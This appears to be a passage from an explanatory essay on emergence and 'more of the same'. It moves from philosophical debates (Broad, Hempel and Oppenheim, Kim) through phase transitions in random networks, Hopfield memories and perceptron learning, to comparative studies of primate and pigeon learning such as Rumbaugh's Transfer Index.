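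The proposal shows how much freedom the scheme allows, since Greenberg made it because he found one level too crowded, not because anyone had discovered a boundary. He grants that such classifications are always somewhat subjective but defends them as useful. His opponents, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell, had objected since 1969 that a ranking from fish to rat to monkey does not follow any real line of descent. The higher animals may still have different abilities, but the objection means that the order of the ranking does not show how one ability grew out of another.

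Supporters of levels also disagreed about how to measure complexity. Greenberg quotes the mathematician Peter Saunders and the biologist Mae-Wan Ho, who start with the number of components in a system and then say that for living things the number of different kinds of component is a better measure. Adding more of the same increases the first number but not the second.

### Emergence relative to a theory

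In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that a property is emergent only relative to a choice of parts, of permitted facts about them, and of a theory for deducing the property from those facts. A property that is emergent under one theory may not be emergent under a better one. They added that some claims of emergence are trivial. For example, nobody can deduce a description of a living thing from physics textbooks as they stand, because it uses words that don't occur in them.

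Broad had noticed part of the difficulty. If one counts "combines with chlorine to give silver chloride" among the properties of silver, then complete knowledge of silver already includes what it forms with chlorine. If one leaves it out, the knowledge may not really be complete. Broad thought the choice made no practical difference, but it can determine whether a property counts as emergent under his definition.

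The history of silver chloride supports Hempel and Oppenheim. Kistler points out in *The Material Mind* that chemists can now deduce a number of its properties from general laws about such compounds, and ultimately from the arrangement of electrons in the atoms. Some of its properties therefore no longer look emergent on Broad's criterion, although the substance has not changed since 1925.

A defender of Broad can reply that he meant what can be deduced from the complete truth, rather than from the chemistry of his day. Broad used the archangel to make this point. The reply works as a matter of definition, but it makes emergence very hard to establish, because nobody knows the complete truth and a failure to deduce something today is weak evidence that no one ever will.

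The smell of ammonia is harder to deduce. The philosopher Herbert Feigl argued that psychologists could map smells by their similarity and then predict where a new perfume would fall. This would refute the claim that every new smell must come as a complete surprise. But the map relies on smells that people already know, so an archangel who had never smelled anything could read the distances between smells and still not know what any of them is like.

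### How quantum mechanics explained the chemical bond

In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, McLaughlin (1992) reports that the distinguished chemist Walther Nernst wrote in 1909 that forty years of work had not explained chemical bonding, and suggested that a force other than electricity might be involved. So when Broad was writing, it was reasonable to think that chemistry had basic laws of its own. McLaughlin restates the doctrine using the idea of configurational forces, which are basic forces that only certain whole arrangements of particles can exert and that no pair of particles exerts. He thinks the idea is coherent and the world could have contained such forces, but that physics has left us with no evidence that it does.

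The simplest bond shows how the explanation works. In the hydrogen molecular ion, two protons share a single electron. The formula for the energy is

H = p²/2m − e²/r₁ − e²/r₂ + e²/R.

The first term is the energy of the electron's motion, where p is its momentum and m its mass. The next two terms come from its attraction to the two protons, at distances r₁ and r₂, and the last from the repulsion between the protons, at distance R. In these terms, e is the electric charge in suitable units. Physicists put this formula into Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, and calculate the lowest possible energy for each value of R. This lowest energy has a minimum at a certain distance, because the electron can spread over both protons. Pushing the protons closer together or pulling them farther apart takes energy, which is why they stay chemically bonded at that distance.

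No term in the formula is specific to chemistry. The calculation requires a law about how charges interact, which nobody could discover by studying one proton alone, but the same law holds for systems that are not molecules, so the bond is a case of mechanism by Broad's own standard. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible for larger molecules, although Broad's hypothetical archangel could still do it.

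Historians disagree about whether this is why people gave the doctrine up. McLaughlin attributes the decline to quantum mechanics, which arrived just after Broad's book, the last major work of the British tradition. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, report finding nobody in the literature of the time who treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Some authors cited the new physics in its favour, and Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact. Hilbert and Sartenaer blame philosophical criticism instead, especially from the logical empiricists, who wanted a single unified science and rejected natural piety. They make a good case about what people thought, but a doctrine can lose its best evidence before anyone notices, and their history does not restore chemical bonding as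 an example of emergence.

A difficulty remains in chemistry. Broad mentioned two compounds, acetone and propionaldehyde, that contain the same atoms in the same proportions but behave very differently because the atoms are arranged differently. Scerri (2024) explains in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that the full quantum formula for the energy is identical for two such compounds, so one cannot strictly derive a molecule's structure from it. In practice, chemists put in the positions of the nuclei by hand. The philosopher Robin Hendry takes this as evidence that structure is emergent. Perhaps it is, but quantum mechanics is notoriously unclear about why anything has a definite position, so the difficulty may have little to do with molecules in particular.

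### Kim's dilemma

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim asked what an emergent property could cause. Suppose a pain emerges from a brain state and makes somebody pull her hand away. Many philosophers accept causal closure, the view that a physical event never needs a cause from outside physics, which Spurrett (1999) calls the Completeness Thesis in *The Completeness of Physics*. If they are right, the hand's movement already has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state, and the pain isn't needed to cause it. Anyone who holds that the pain is needed must reject closure.

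The same question arises if the pain causes only another mental event, such as a wish for an aspirin. On the emergentist's view, that wish depends on a further brain state, so the pain must bring about that brain state to bring about the wish. The hand's movement could have two separate causes, each of them sufficient, as when two bullets hit a man at once, but it would be strange if this happened every time anybody felt anything.

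Hilbert and Sartenaer note that Stephen Pepper raised much the same dilemma in 1926. Broad would probably have accepted its second half and denied closure, since trans-ordinal laws are supposed to affect how matter moves. This position is consistent but bold, because particles somewhere in a living body would have to move in ways that the general laws of physics don't predict. Spurrett concludes that the evidence for closure clearly outweighs the evidence against it.

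Kistler replies differently. He agrees that the parts determine the emergent property, but denies that they are identical to it or that they cause it, since the parts and the property exist at the same time. A metal's conductivity depends on its electrons in this way, and nobody concludes that conductivity has no effects. The comparison makes emergent causes much less mysterious, but it does less to answer Kim, who can say that the electrons produce all the effects and that "conductivity" is our name for what they do together.

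### What is left of the doctrine

Hempel and Oppenheim leave room for a modest emergentism, close to what Lewes had in mind, in which "emergent" means "not deducible from current theory". Such claims are often true and worth making, as long as nobody mistakes them for claims about what is possible. The absolute form remains coherent, but its defenders cannot support it just by pointing to something scientists have not yet explained.

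McLaughlin's argument removes the absolute form's best case in chemistry and, given what biologists have since learned about DNA, most of its appeal in biology. It does not work against people who never used deduction as the test of emergence. The philosopher Mario Bunge, whom Kistler quotes with approval, held that "explained emergence is still emergence". On this view, a molecule has powers that its separate atoms lack, even if a physicist can explain those powers.

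Kim's dilemma does not threaten Bedau's weak emergence, in which the whole has no powers beyond those of its interacting parts. A strong emergentist can escape the dilemma only by denying closure or by finding a fault in the picture of levels Kim relies on. Felt qualities remain the hardest case for everyone, and both Kim and McLaughlin treated them as a partial exception. But even if Broad was right that the smell of ammonia cannot be deduced, this would not show that anything else a large system does is beyond deduction.

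Broad's remark about the taps is his most durable point on the question of adding more of the same. People learn how parts combine from the wholes they have examined, and they assume that the rule still holds when they apply it to a much larger whole. The assumption is often very well supported, as it is for gravity. But a rule that fits ten parts may leave out an interaction too weak to notice until there are ten million. A prediction from the small case will then fail, even though everything about the large one can be explained.

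## Phase transitions: how a smooth change produces an abrupt one

A whole can also start to behave differently while the rules for its parts stay the same. This happens in a phase transition, where a system's overall behaviour changes abruptly when a smoothly varied quantity passes a critical value. The freezing of water as it cools is an example. This section is mainly about abruptness, one of the four meanings of "new in kind", though some of its examples also involve novelty. None is a case of strong emergence, because the change follows from the rules for the parts.

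### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The American physicist Philip Anderson published "More Is Different" in *Science* in 1972. He was answering particle physicists who thought that only their own work was fundamental and that everyone else was working out the consequences. Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that knowing those laws enables anyone to start from them and "reconstruct the universe". For example, physicists had all the basic laws they needed to explain superconductivity about thirty years before anyone did.

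Anderson's claim is weaker than Broad's. Broad's archangel could derive everything Anderson discusses, whereas human physicists usually have to see a phenomenon before looking for its derivation.

Anderson also had a mechanism in mind, which physicists call broken symmetry. A law is symmetrical if it treats two possibilities, such as up and down, in the same way. A system breaks the symmetry when it settles into one of them. His main example starts with ammonia, whose nitrogen atom sits above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. It could just as well sit below, and quantum mechanics allows it to pass through the triangle to the other side. It does this about thirty billion times a second, so over any longer period the nitrogen has no fixed side. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but much heavier atoms, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. The sugar molecules that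 living things make, with about forty atoms each, all twist the same way and never flip. Some crystals have a positive and a negative end. Reversing such a crystal would leave its energy unchanged, but it is so large that it would not reverse itself in the lifetime of the universe.

The rate of flipping is a matter of degree, but the crystal has a lasting direction that an ammonia molecule lacks. Strictly, only an infinitely large crystal would never flip. Anderson accepts this and says that real bodies only approach the infinite case.

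Anderson ends "More Is Different" by remarking that, according to Marx, quantitative differences become qualitative ones. Marx does write this in *Capital*, but he credits Hegel with the discovery, and it was Engels who called it a law of nature. Anderson thinks a conversation in Paris in the 1920s makes the point better. Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us, and Ernest Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money. The conversation probably never took place, since Fitzgerald wrote the first line in one short story and Hemingway wrote the retort in another. It is also odd support for Anderson, because most people take Hemingway to be denying that the rich differ in kind. Anderson does not calculate where any threshold lies, a task that requires a model simple enough to solve.

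### A random network, step by step

The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied such a model around 1960. It has n nodes, and each pair is linked with the same probability p, independently of the other pairs. Each node then has c = (n − 1)p links on average. A cluster is a set of nodes that one can travel between along links. Newman's *Random graphs as models of networks* illustrates the two extremes with people as the nodes. If we link only those who have talked to each other in the last sixty seconds, the clusters are presumably all tiny. If we link every pair who have ever talked to each other, one cluster contains a large part of the population.

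The change from one situation to the other takes only a few lines to derive, as Brooks (2023), in *A tutorial on networks in social systems*, shows. Let S be the share of nodes in the giant cluster, meaning one that grows in proportion to the whole network. A node is outside it only if none of the other n − 1 nodes connects it to the cluster. A given other node fails to do so if there is no link to it, which has probability 1 − p, or if there is a link but that node is outside as well, which has probability p(1 − S). These add up to 1 − pS. Since this has to happen for all the other nodes,

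1 − S = (1 − pS)ⁿ⁻¹.

Replacing p with c/(n − 1) makes the right-hand side very close to exp(−cS) when n is large, so

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation, and whether there is another solution depends on c. Plotted against S, the left side is a straight line with slope 1, and the right side is a curve that starts at zero with slope c and flattens out. If c is 1 or less, the curve starts no steeper than the line and never meets it again. If c is greater than 1, the curve first rises above the line but has to cross it later, because the curve never exceeds 1. The critical value is therefore c = 1.

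One can find the second solution by guessing a value for S and using each answer as the next guess. For c = 2, starting from S = 1, this gives 0.865, 0.823, 0.807 and eventually 0.797. For c = 0.5, it gives 0.39, 0.18, 0.09 and eventually zero.

| Average links per node (c) | Share of nodes in the largest cluster (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 |

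Here c is the control quantity, which changes smoothly. S, the overall quantity, describes the whole network, and physicists call it the order parameter. S rises from zero without a jump at the critical value, c = 1, and is still only about 0.02 at c = 1.01, which is why *The structure and function of complex networks* classes transitions of this sort as continuous. The abrupt change is in how S responds to extra links. Below c = 1 they add nothing to S, but just above it S rises about twice as fast as c.

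The thousandth link works in the same way as the first. Yet when c is above 1, a rumour can spread from one person to a fixed share of the population, however large the population is, while below 1 it soon dies out. Each person the rumour reaches has about c other people to pass it on to, so if c is less than 1, each round of gossip is on average smaller than the last.

Adding nodes can also take the network past the critical value, depending on what stays constant. Suppose any two people have a one in a thousand chance of being linked. Among 500 people, c is about 0.5 and there is no giant cluster, while among 2,000 people, c is about 2 and four fifths of them belong to one. But if everyone has half a link on average, even a billion people will form only small clusters. So adding more of the same produces a transition here if the chance of a link stays constant, but not if the average number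 of links per person stays at half.

### Why the change is exactly sharp only in an infinite system

In any finite network, the average size of the largest cluster changes smoothly with p. The probability of getting one particular network with m links is pᵐ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵐ, where M is the number of pairs of nodes. The average is the sum, over finitely many possible networks, of this probability times the size of the largest cluster, so it is a polynomial in p, and the graph of a polynomial has no corners. The corner at c = 1 appears only in the limit as n goes to infinity.

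Nachmias and Peres, in *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window*, prove how quickly finite networks approach this limit. When c is below 1, the largest cluster grows only as the logarithm of n, and when c is above 1, it grows in proportion to n. In between is a blurred region, roughly n to the power −1/3 wide, where the largest cluster has about n to the power 2/3 nodes and its size varies a lot by chance. In a network of a thousand nodes, this region covers values of c within about 0.1 of the critical value, and the largest cluster contains around a tenth of the nodes. In a network of a million nodes, the region shrinks to about 0.01 and the cluster to around one per cent.

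Strictly speaking, therefore, no real network has a phase transition, but this is not very important, since nobody watching a million nodes would notice the missing corner. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Chover (1987) reached a similar conclusion about simulated patches of brain tissue. He showed that infinite arrays of model neurons must have transitions. Finite arrays may not have them in the strict sense, but their temporary behaviour can still change qualitatively near the critical values.

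### Hopfield's memory network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories in the connections between simple units. Each of its N model neurons has the value +1 or −1, so a memory is a pattern of N such values. To store a set of patterns, one gives each pair of neurons i and j a connection of strength

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (the sum, over all stored patterns, of xᵢxⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the values of the two neurons in a pattern. The connection is positive if the two usually agree and negative if they usually differ. To recall a pattern, one starts the network from a damaged copy. Each neuron in turn adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the strengths of the connections, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. One way to picture this, which Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) discuss in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*,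 is as a ball rolling downhill in a landscape whose valleys are the stored patterns. No single neuron or connection contains a pattern, so recall is an ability that the parts lack.

The control quantity is the load, the number of patterns divided by the number of neurons. Suppose the patterns are random and the network has reached one of them exactly. Each neuron receives a signal of size 1 that favours its correct value, plus interference from the other patterns. The interference behaves like random noise with a typical size equal to the square root of the load. At a load of 0.05, the interference outweighs the signal for about four neurons in a million. At 0.14, it does so for about four in a thousand, and those neurons take the wrong value and then push others towards wrong values. Below the critical load the errors eventually stop spreading, but above it they multiply until the network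 has lost the pattern.

Hopfield's simulations suggested that recall fails at a load of about 0.15. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated a critical load of about 0.138 for very large networks. Unlike the share S in the random network, the quality of recall jumps. Just below the critical load, fewer than two per cent of the neurons are wrong, and just above it the network settles into states that hardly resemble the pattern.

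Adding patterns to such a network eventually destroys its ability to recall them, but adding neurons can create that ability. With 200 patterns, a network of 1,000 neurons has a load of 0.2 and recalls nothing reliably, while a network of 2,000 neurons that follows the same rule has a load of 0.1 and works well. These figures apply to random patterns. Patterns that resemble each other, as faces do, interfere with each other more.

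### A jump in learning from examples

A perceptron is one of the simplest learning machines. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Here, every weight is also either +1 or −1. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) describes a set-up that physicists use to study how a perceptron learns. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" of the same design has to infer the weights from the labelled examples. The control quantity is the number of examples per weight, and the overall quantity is the share of new inputs that the student labels wrongly.

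The student needs at least one example per weight, because each label settles at most one yes-or-no question and there is one such question for each weight. The Hungarian physicist Géza Györgyi calculated in 1990 that the best possible student goes abruptly from frequent errors to none at slightly more than one example per weight. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* puts the critical value at about 1.245. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the formula physicists had long used, evaluated it numerically, and reported a value of 1.249 in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017). According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the number of students that fit every example is exponentially large below the critical value, and only the teacher fits above it.

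A rough count explains why the student does not get gradually closer to the teacher. Consider all students that differ from the teacher in a share d of their weights. There are about exp(N·h) of them, where h = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). Each disagrees with the teacher on a share q = (1/π) arccos(1 − 2d) of random inputs, so it survives any one example with probability 1 − q. After αN examples, the average number of survivors is about

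exp(N × [h + α ln(1 − q)]).

This number collapses to zero once α is larger than h divided by −ln(1 − q).

| Weights that differ from the teacher's | New inputs the student gets wrong | Examples per weight that eliminate all such students |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.85 |
| 16% | 26% | 1.45 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The examples rule out near-copies of the teacher first, because there are few of them and even a small difference in weights changes many answers. The last wrong students to be ruled out still get about a quarter of new inputs wrong, and then only the teacher is left. The count puts the jump a little too high, at 1.45, because a few unusual sets of examples leave very many students and raise the average.

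The jump depends on restricting the weights to two values. Barbier and colleagues also studied a perceptron whose weights are either zero or drawn from a bell curve, and its error falls smoothly as the number of examples grows. So two machines that use the same rule to turn inputs into answers can differ in whether they have a threshold.

Even when the examples determine the answer, finding it may be impractical. The efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analysed reaches perfect scores only above about 1.493 examples per weight. They knew of no efficient method that works between 1.249 and 1.493, and suspected that none exists. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes a similar gap for a student trained with a lot of random noise. Perfect agreement with the teacher becomes the most stable state when the number of examples per weight, divided by the noise level, reaches 1.69.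 But a poor state can persist until this ratio reaches 2.08, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

Barbier and colleagues' most extreme case is a rule that depends only on whether the total is far from zero in either direction. With a suitable cut-off, even the best possible student does no better than chance until it has one example per weight, and then it can get every answer right. This is a difference in kind by definition, since the student has none of the ability below the threshold. In practice, their efficient algorithm needed about 1.566 examples per weight, and a standard neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, from a much larger training set.

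### From solvable models to real systems

In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, predicted that large AI systems would change suddenly from disjointed parts into coherent structures as their parts became connected beyond a critical level. Many AI programs of the time consisted of hand-written rules or networks of linked concepts. If each rule triggers fewer than one other rule on average, a chain of reasoning soon stops, but if the average is above one, the chain can spread through much of the program. A developer who had tested only small versions might not expect the change.

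Researchers found abrupt changes in AI, although not quite the ones Huberman and Hogg described. Selman's *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions* (1995) discusses problems in which a program has to satisfy many constraints at once, such as drawing up a timetable. A solution is usually easy to find when there are few constraints for each variable, and there is usually none when there are many. The hardest problems lie between these cases, near a critical ratio of constraints to variables. This transition occurs in the problems people give a program, so it does not show that a program gains a new ability as it grows.

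The random network, Hopfield's network and the perceptron prove that more of the same can, by itself, abruptly change how a whole behaves. They also show that we can sometimes calculate the critical value in advance, so Anderson's pessimism about constructing the whole from its parts is too sweeping for these cases. They don't prove that any particular brain or program has a critical value, because all three are what McKenzie calls toy models, which leave out nearly everything except the least that a phenomenon requires.

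Simple models leave out details that can move a threshold or remove it. Newman compares a random network with the nervous system of a small worm, which has 282 neurons in his data. Two neurons that share a neighbour are linked 28 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent in a random network of the same size. He also gives a more general condition for a giant cluster to form, which depends on how the links are distributed among the nodes. Suppose nine tenths of the nodes have two links and the rest have one. The average is 1.9, well above the simple model's critical value of 1, but the network consists of short chains and has no giant cluster. If a tenth of the nodes have five links and the rest have none, the average is only 0.5, but a giant cluster forms among the linked nodes.

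Finding a giant cluster in a real network also doesn't show that the cluster appeared abruptly. Newman points out that almost all studied networks are above the transition, perhaps because people rarely think to study things that are barely connected.

Comparing systems of several sizes gives better evidence. In the random network, the blurred region becomes ten times narrower when the number of nodes grows a thousandfold. If a steep rise in some ability reflects a transition of this kind, the rise should also become steeper in larger systems, at a predictable rate. A steep curve from systems of one size cannot establish that there is a transition, because rapid improvement without one can produce the same curve.

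## Nissen's argument: larger brains and different ways of learning

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". His theory that species change by small steps fits this claim but does not require it. A random network gains its links one at a time and still forms a giant cluster. A brain could likewise grow a little in each generation and, at some size, begin to learn in a different way. In the twentieth century, psychologists looked for such a change by giving the same problems to animals with different-sized brains.

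Few people knew chimpanzees as well as Henry Nissen did. Robert Yerkes, who was building up a laboratory for ape research at Yale, hired him in 1929. Nissen worked with chimpanzees until his death in 1958, by which time he directed the Yerkes laboratories in Florida. He set out his views in "Phylogenetic Comparison", a chapter in the *Handbook of Experimental Psychology* (1951). Carmichael (1965) writes in *Henry Wieghorst Nissen* that in this chapter Nissen discusses methods of comparing species and recommends studying a mental process by following its origin and growth in the individual.

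Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, cites the chapter, along with work by four other psychologists, for the warning that a difference in scores alone doesn't establish a difference in intelligence. If monkeys need 200 trials to learn a problem and rats need 600, the rats may be less intelligent, but they may also see the objects less clearly, handle them less easily or care less about the food.

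If this argument about evidence is right, we can infer little about two animals' minds from a difference in amount unless we can also show that they learn in different ways. Carmichael's summary of the chapter does not include the bolder claim that enough additional brain produces a different way of learning. Duane Rumbaugh, who tested that claim experimentally, is a better source for it.

To solve this, Thomas ignored speed and asked what an animal can learn at all when the conditions suit it. This removes some of the unfairness, since it is easier to find conditions that suit one species than conditions that suit two equally. He arranged learning in eight levels and assumed that most of them require the ones below. The lowest is habituation, as when an animal stops reacting to a harmless noise, and the highest is learning concepts of the form "this if and only if that". But the levels rank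 tasks and don't explain what a brain needs in order to learn at a higher level.

### The Transfer Index

Rumbaugh dealt with the unfairness by bringing every animal to the same standard before testing it. In the procedure Rumbaugh (1995) describes in *Primate Language and Cognition*, an experimenter presents two objects that differ clearly in size, colour and shape, one of which always brings food. The animal keeps choosing until it is right at a set rate, either 67 or 84 per cent of the time. The experimenter then switches which object brings food and counts how often the animal chooses correctly. The experimenter repeats this sequence with many new pairs of objects.

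*Age effects on transfer index performance and executive control in baboons* (Bonté, Kemp and Fagot, 2014) describes the procedure. Seven or eight correct choices in the first eleven count as 67 per cent, and nine count as 84 per cent. If an animal gets more right than the standard allows, the experimenters drop that pair because the animal has learned too much. They also ignore the first choice after the swap, because the animal cannot yet know that anything has changed.

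The score is a ratio:

Transfer Index = (percentage correct after the swap) / (percentage correct before it).

Rumbaugh gives the example of an animal that is trained until it gets 67 per cent right and then gets 78 per cent right after the roles are swapped. Its index is 78/67, or 1.16, which is above 1 because it scored higher after the swap than it had to in training. An animal that got only 40 per cent right after the swap would have an index of 0.60.

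The two training standards can separate two ways of learning. If an animal learns purely by habit, its tendency to pick the red cube grows each time it does so and eats. Training to 84 per cent leaves a stronger tendency than training to 67 per cent, so the animal should do worse after the swap if it was trained to the higher standard. A second animal might learn a rule that works for every pair, which is to stay with an object while it yields food and change when it stops. This animal can detect the swap after one failure. More training does it no harm and may even help, because an animal that is sure where the food was can be sure that something has changed.

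Rumbaugh reported a contrast of this sort in 1971. As Bonté and colleagues recount, gorillas and gibbons gradually learned to choose correctly from the second trial after a swap. Talapoins, very small African monkeys, did worse, especially after training to the higher standard.

By 1995 Rumbaugh had results for 121 primates of several species. For each species he compared the percentage correct after the swap when training had gone to 84 per cent with the percentage when training had stopped at 67. Prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) and the smaller monkeys generally did worse after the additional training, while great apes and the larger monkeys did better. Rumbaugh called this a qualitative shift, and he found that the change in score correlated closely with several measures of size.

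| Measure for each species | Correlation with the change in score |
|---|---|
| Body weight | 0.88 |
| Brain weight | 0.84 |
| Extra brain volume | 0.82 |
| Extra neurons | 0.79 |
| Encephalisation coefficient | Not significant |

The "extra" volume and neurons are the psychologist Harry Jerison's estimates of what an animal has beyond the needs of a body its size. The encephalisation coefficient also relates brain to body, but as a proportion rather than an amount. Squirrel monkeys and talapoins have higher coefficients than gorillas because their brains are large for their bodies, yet they did much worse on the test. On these figures, the total quantity of brain matters more than the proportion, as someone who believes in the effects of "more of the same" would expect.

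Rumbaugh's evidence placed the apes and the larger monkeys on the same side of the break as humans. He firmly defended Darwin's idea of continuity between apes and humans.

### Whether the brain explains the result

Body weight predicts the change in score at least as well as any measure of the brain does. Brain weight and body weight also correlate with each other at 0.96, so large primates nearly always have large brains. The usual way to separate two such measures is to calculate the correlation for one while holding the other constant. For brain weight, with body weight held constant, Rumbaugh's figures give

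(0.84 − 0.88 × 0.96) / √[(1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)] ≈ −0.04,

which is practically zero. The same calculation for body weight, with brain weight held constant, gives about 0.48. Nobody should conclude from this that muscle solves puzzles. There were few species, and when two measures are so closely linked, small errors in either can change the answer a good deal. But the figures cannot distinguish the effect of a big brain from the effect of being a big animal. Large primates also live longer, grow up more slowly and have bigger hands.

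The great apes are also closely related to one another. If they all inherited their way of learning from one ancestor, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

One point on Rumbaugh's graph represents five chimpanzees and bonobos that had learned to communicate with symbols. They performed unusually well, which he attributed to their enriched upbringing. So experience can raise the score without a larger brain. He also found no reliable link between brain size and score within a species, except as the brain grew to maturity. This is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because brain size varies much less within a species than between a lemur and a gorilla.

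### What a change of sign can show

The other doubtful step is inferring a new way of learning from a score that changes sign. Suppose that additional training has two effects in every species. It strengthens the old habit, which lowers the score after the swap by 10 percentage points, and it helps the animal notice that the rewards have changed. If this second effect raises the score by 2, 8, 12 and 18 points in four species with increasingly large brains, the net changes are −8, −2, +2 and +8. More training hurts the first two species and helps the other two, but all four have both processes. The sign changes only because the second effect becomes larger than the first.

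Bonté and colleagues' tests on baboons show how little the sign may mean. Nineteen Guinea baboons worked through hundreds of pairs of coloured shapes on touchscreens. After the swap, they averaged 70.2 per cent correct if they had trained to 67 per cent, and 67.3 per cent if they had trained to 84. Fifteen did worse after more training and four did better, with changes ranging from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 5. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the four had a mechanism the others lacked.

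Bonté and colleagues report the result as a drop in the Transfer Index from 1.05 to 0.80 and conclude that the baboons learned more by association than by abstract reasoning. Most of the drop comes from dividing the second score by 84 instead of 67. If the baboons had scored 70.2 per cent both times, their index would still have fallen to 0.84. They would have needed 88 per cent the second time to keep an index of 1.05. Rumbaugh's 1995 graph avoids this problem by using the percentages themselves.

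The sequence of choices after a swap is better evidence than the sign. An animal that follows the rule should switch at once, while one acting from habit should keep choosing the old object. The baboons fit neither description. Not counting the first trial, they touched the old object about once more, on average, before trying the new one, as an animal choosing at random would. A single unrewarded choice seems to have undone most of their habit without teaching them to choose the new object. The apes' accuracy from the second trial is therefore Rumbaugh's best evidence for a different way of learning, and it doesn't depend on the change of sign.

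Age made a large difference among the baboons. After training to 67 per cent correct, the best performer, a male aged three, got 86.5 per cent right after the swap, and the worst, a female of nearly fourteen, got 40.8 per cent. Baboons that did poorly also tended to do poorly on a version of a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing, but the correlation, 0.47 across 17 animals, fell just short of statistical significance. Bonté and colleagues take this as a sign that the Transfer Index measures flexibility. If so, flexibility varies widely even within one species.

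### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985 the British psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in amount. He excluded humans because he thought language set them apart. He too used "a difference in kind" to mean a mechanism that one species has and another lacks. He called his proposal the null hypothesis, meaning the assumption investigators should keep until the evidence forces them to give it up.

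Macphail argued that apparent differences may come from what the psychologist M. E. Bitterman had called contextual variables. These are features of the experiment, such as the animal's hunger or what it has to see and do, that affect the result but have nothing to do with intelligence. Most of the other psychologists who commented on the proposal disliked it, and one called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". A more useful criticism was that without an agreed scale of intelligence, nobody can say whether species differ in amount. Macphail admitted that there is no finite list of contextual variables, so investigators can never rule them all out, and a defender of his hypothesis can always blame an animal's failure on the experiment.

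Even so, this suspicion has often turned out to be correct. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews several cases in which pigeons seemed to lack an ability that monkeys had. In one task, a bird sees a sample shape and then has to peck whichever of two other shapes matches it. Pigeons learned to do this with the training shapes but failed with new ones. They appeared to have memorised particular displays instead of learning to look for a match.

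Two changes to the training removed the difference. Pigeons could apply what they had learned to new shapes if they had to peck the sample ten or twenty times before the choices appeared, but not if they pecked it once or not at all. In a later experiment, birds that pecked twenty times still failed after training with only two shapes, but succeeded after training with three. Two shapes give only four possible displays, which a pigeon can learn one by one, but three give twelve, and looking for the match is then easier than learning each display. With these changes, the pigeons performed as well on new shapes as monkeys did, although the early experiments alone would have suggested a difference in kind.

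Another case is harder to explain away. Both monkeys and pigeons can learn to touch five pictures in a fixed order, A to E. When an experimenter then shows just two of them, monkeys take longer to respond the further along the list the first picture comes, as though they were running through the list from the start. Pigeons show no such delay, and at first they also failed on pairs from the middle of the list. Colombo and Scarf found that pigeons did well on a middle pair if it appeared occasionally among the ordinary trials. So the birds knew the order, but they may have looked it up in a different way from monkeys, and the difference in timing is the sort of evidence that could reveal this.

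The two psychologists took up this point in a companion paper. Scarf and Colombo (2020), in *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, argue that investigators should compare the animals' errors and delays as well as their success, since two species can reach the same score by different methods. They give two examples:

1. Number. Two monkeys learned to put pictures in order by how many items they contained, from one to four. Four pigeons did the same with numbers up to three. Faced with pairs of larger numbers that they had never ordered before, the monkeys were right 74 per cent of the time and the pigeons 73.6 per cent. Both did better when the numbers were further apart, and worse when the ratio between them was close to one.
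2. Spelling. Six baboons and four pigeons learned to tell four-letter English words from nonsense strings. With new words the baboons scored 62.1 per cent and the pigeons 63. Both tended to accept a word with its middle letters reversed, such as DNOE for DONE, as people also do.

Scarf and Colombo conclude that pigeons and primates do these tasks by the same mechanism. The similar errors are good evidence for this, though the spelling scores are not very high, and two monkeys and four pigeons make a small sample. The baboons learned between 81 and 308 words in six weeks, while the pigeons took around two years to learn between 26 and 58. Calendar time is a rough measure of training, because animals may do different numbers of trials each day, but even the fastest pigeon learned words at less than a twentieth of the rate of the slowest baboon.

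Colombo and Scarf keep half of Macphail's hypothesis. They find no differences in kind among the animals they reviewed but think the differences in amount are real. The main difference is how carefully an experimenter has to arrange a task before the animal can show what it can do. They attribute primates' greater flexibility in this respect to their additional cortex, though none of the experiments they describe varied or measured the cortex. On their view, Rumbaugh's small monkeys might also reverse their choices readily if someone found the right way to train them.

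### A gap between humans and other animals

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, reject Darwin's claim for human beings. They accept that our bodies and brains are continuous with those of other animals, but argue that this continuity hides an equally deep break between human and animal minds. They think only people come close to working as a physical symbol system, which represents things by symbols and can recombine those symbols by rules, regardless of what they stand for. They also argue that language and culture are not enough to explain the gap, because it appears in nearly every area of thought.

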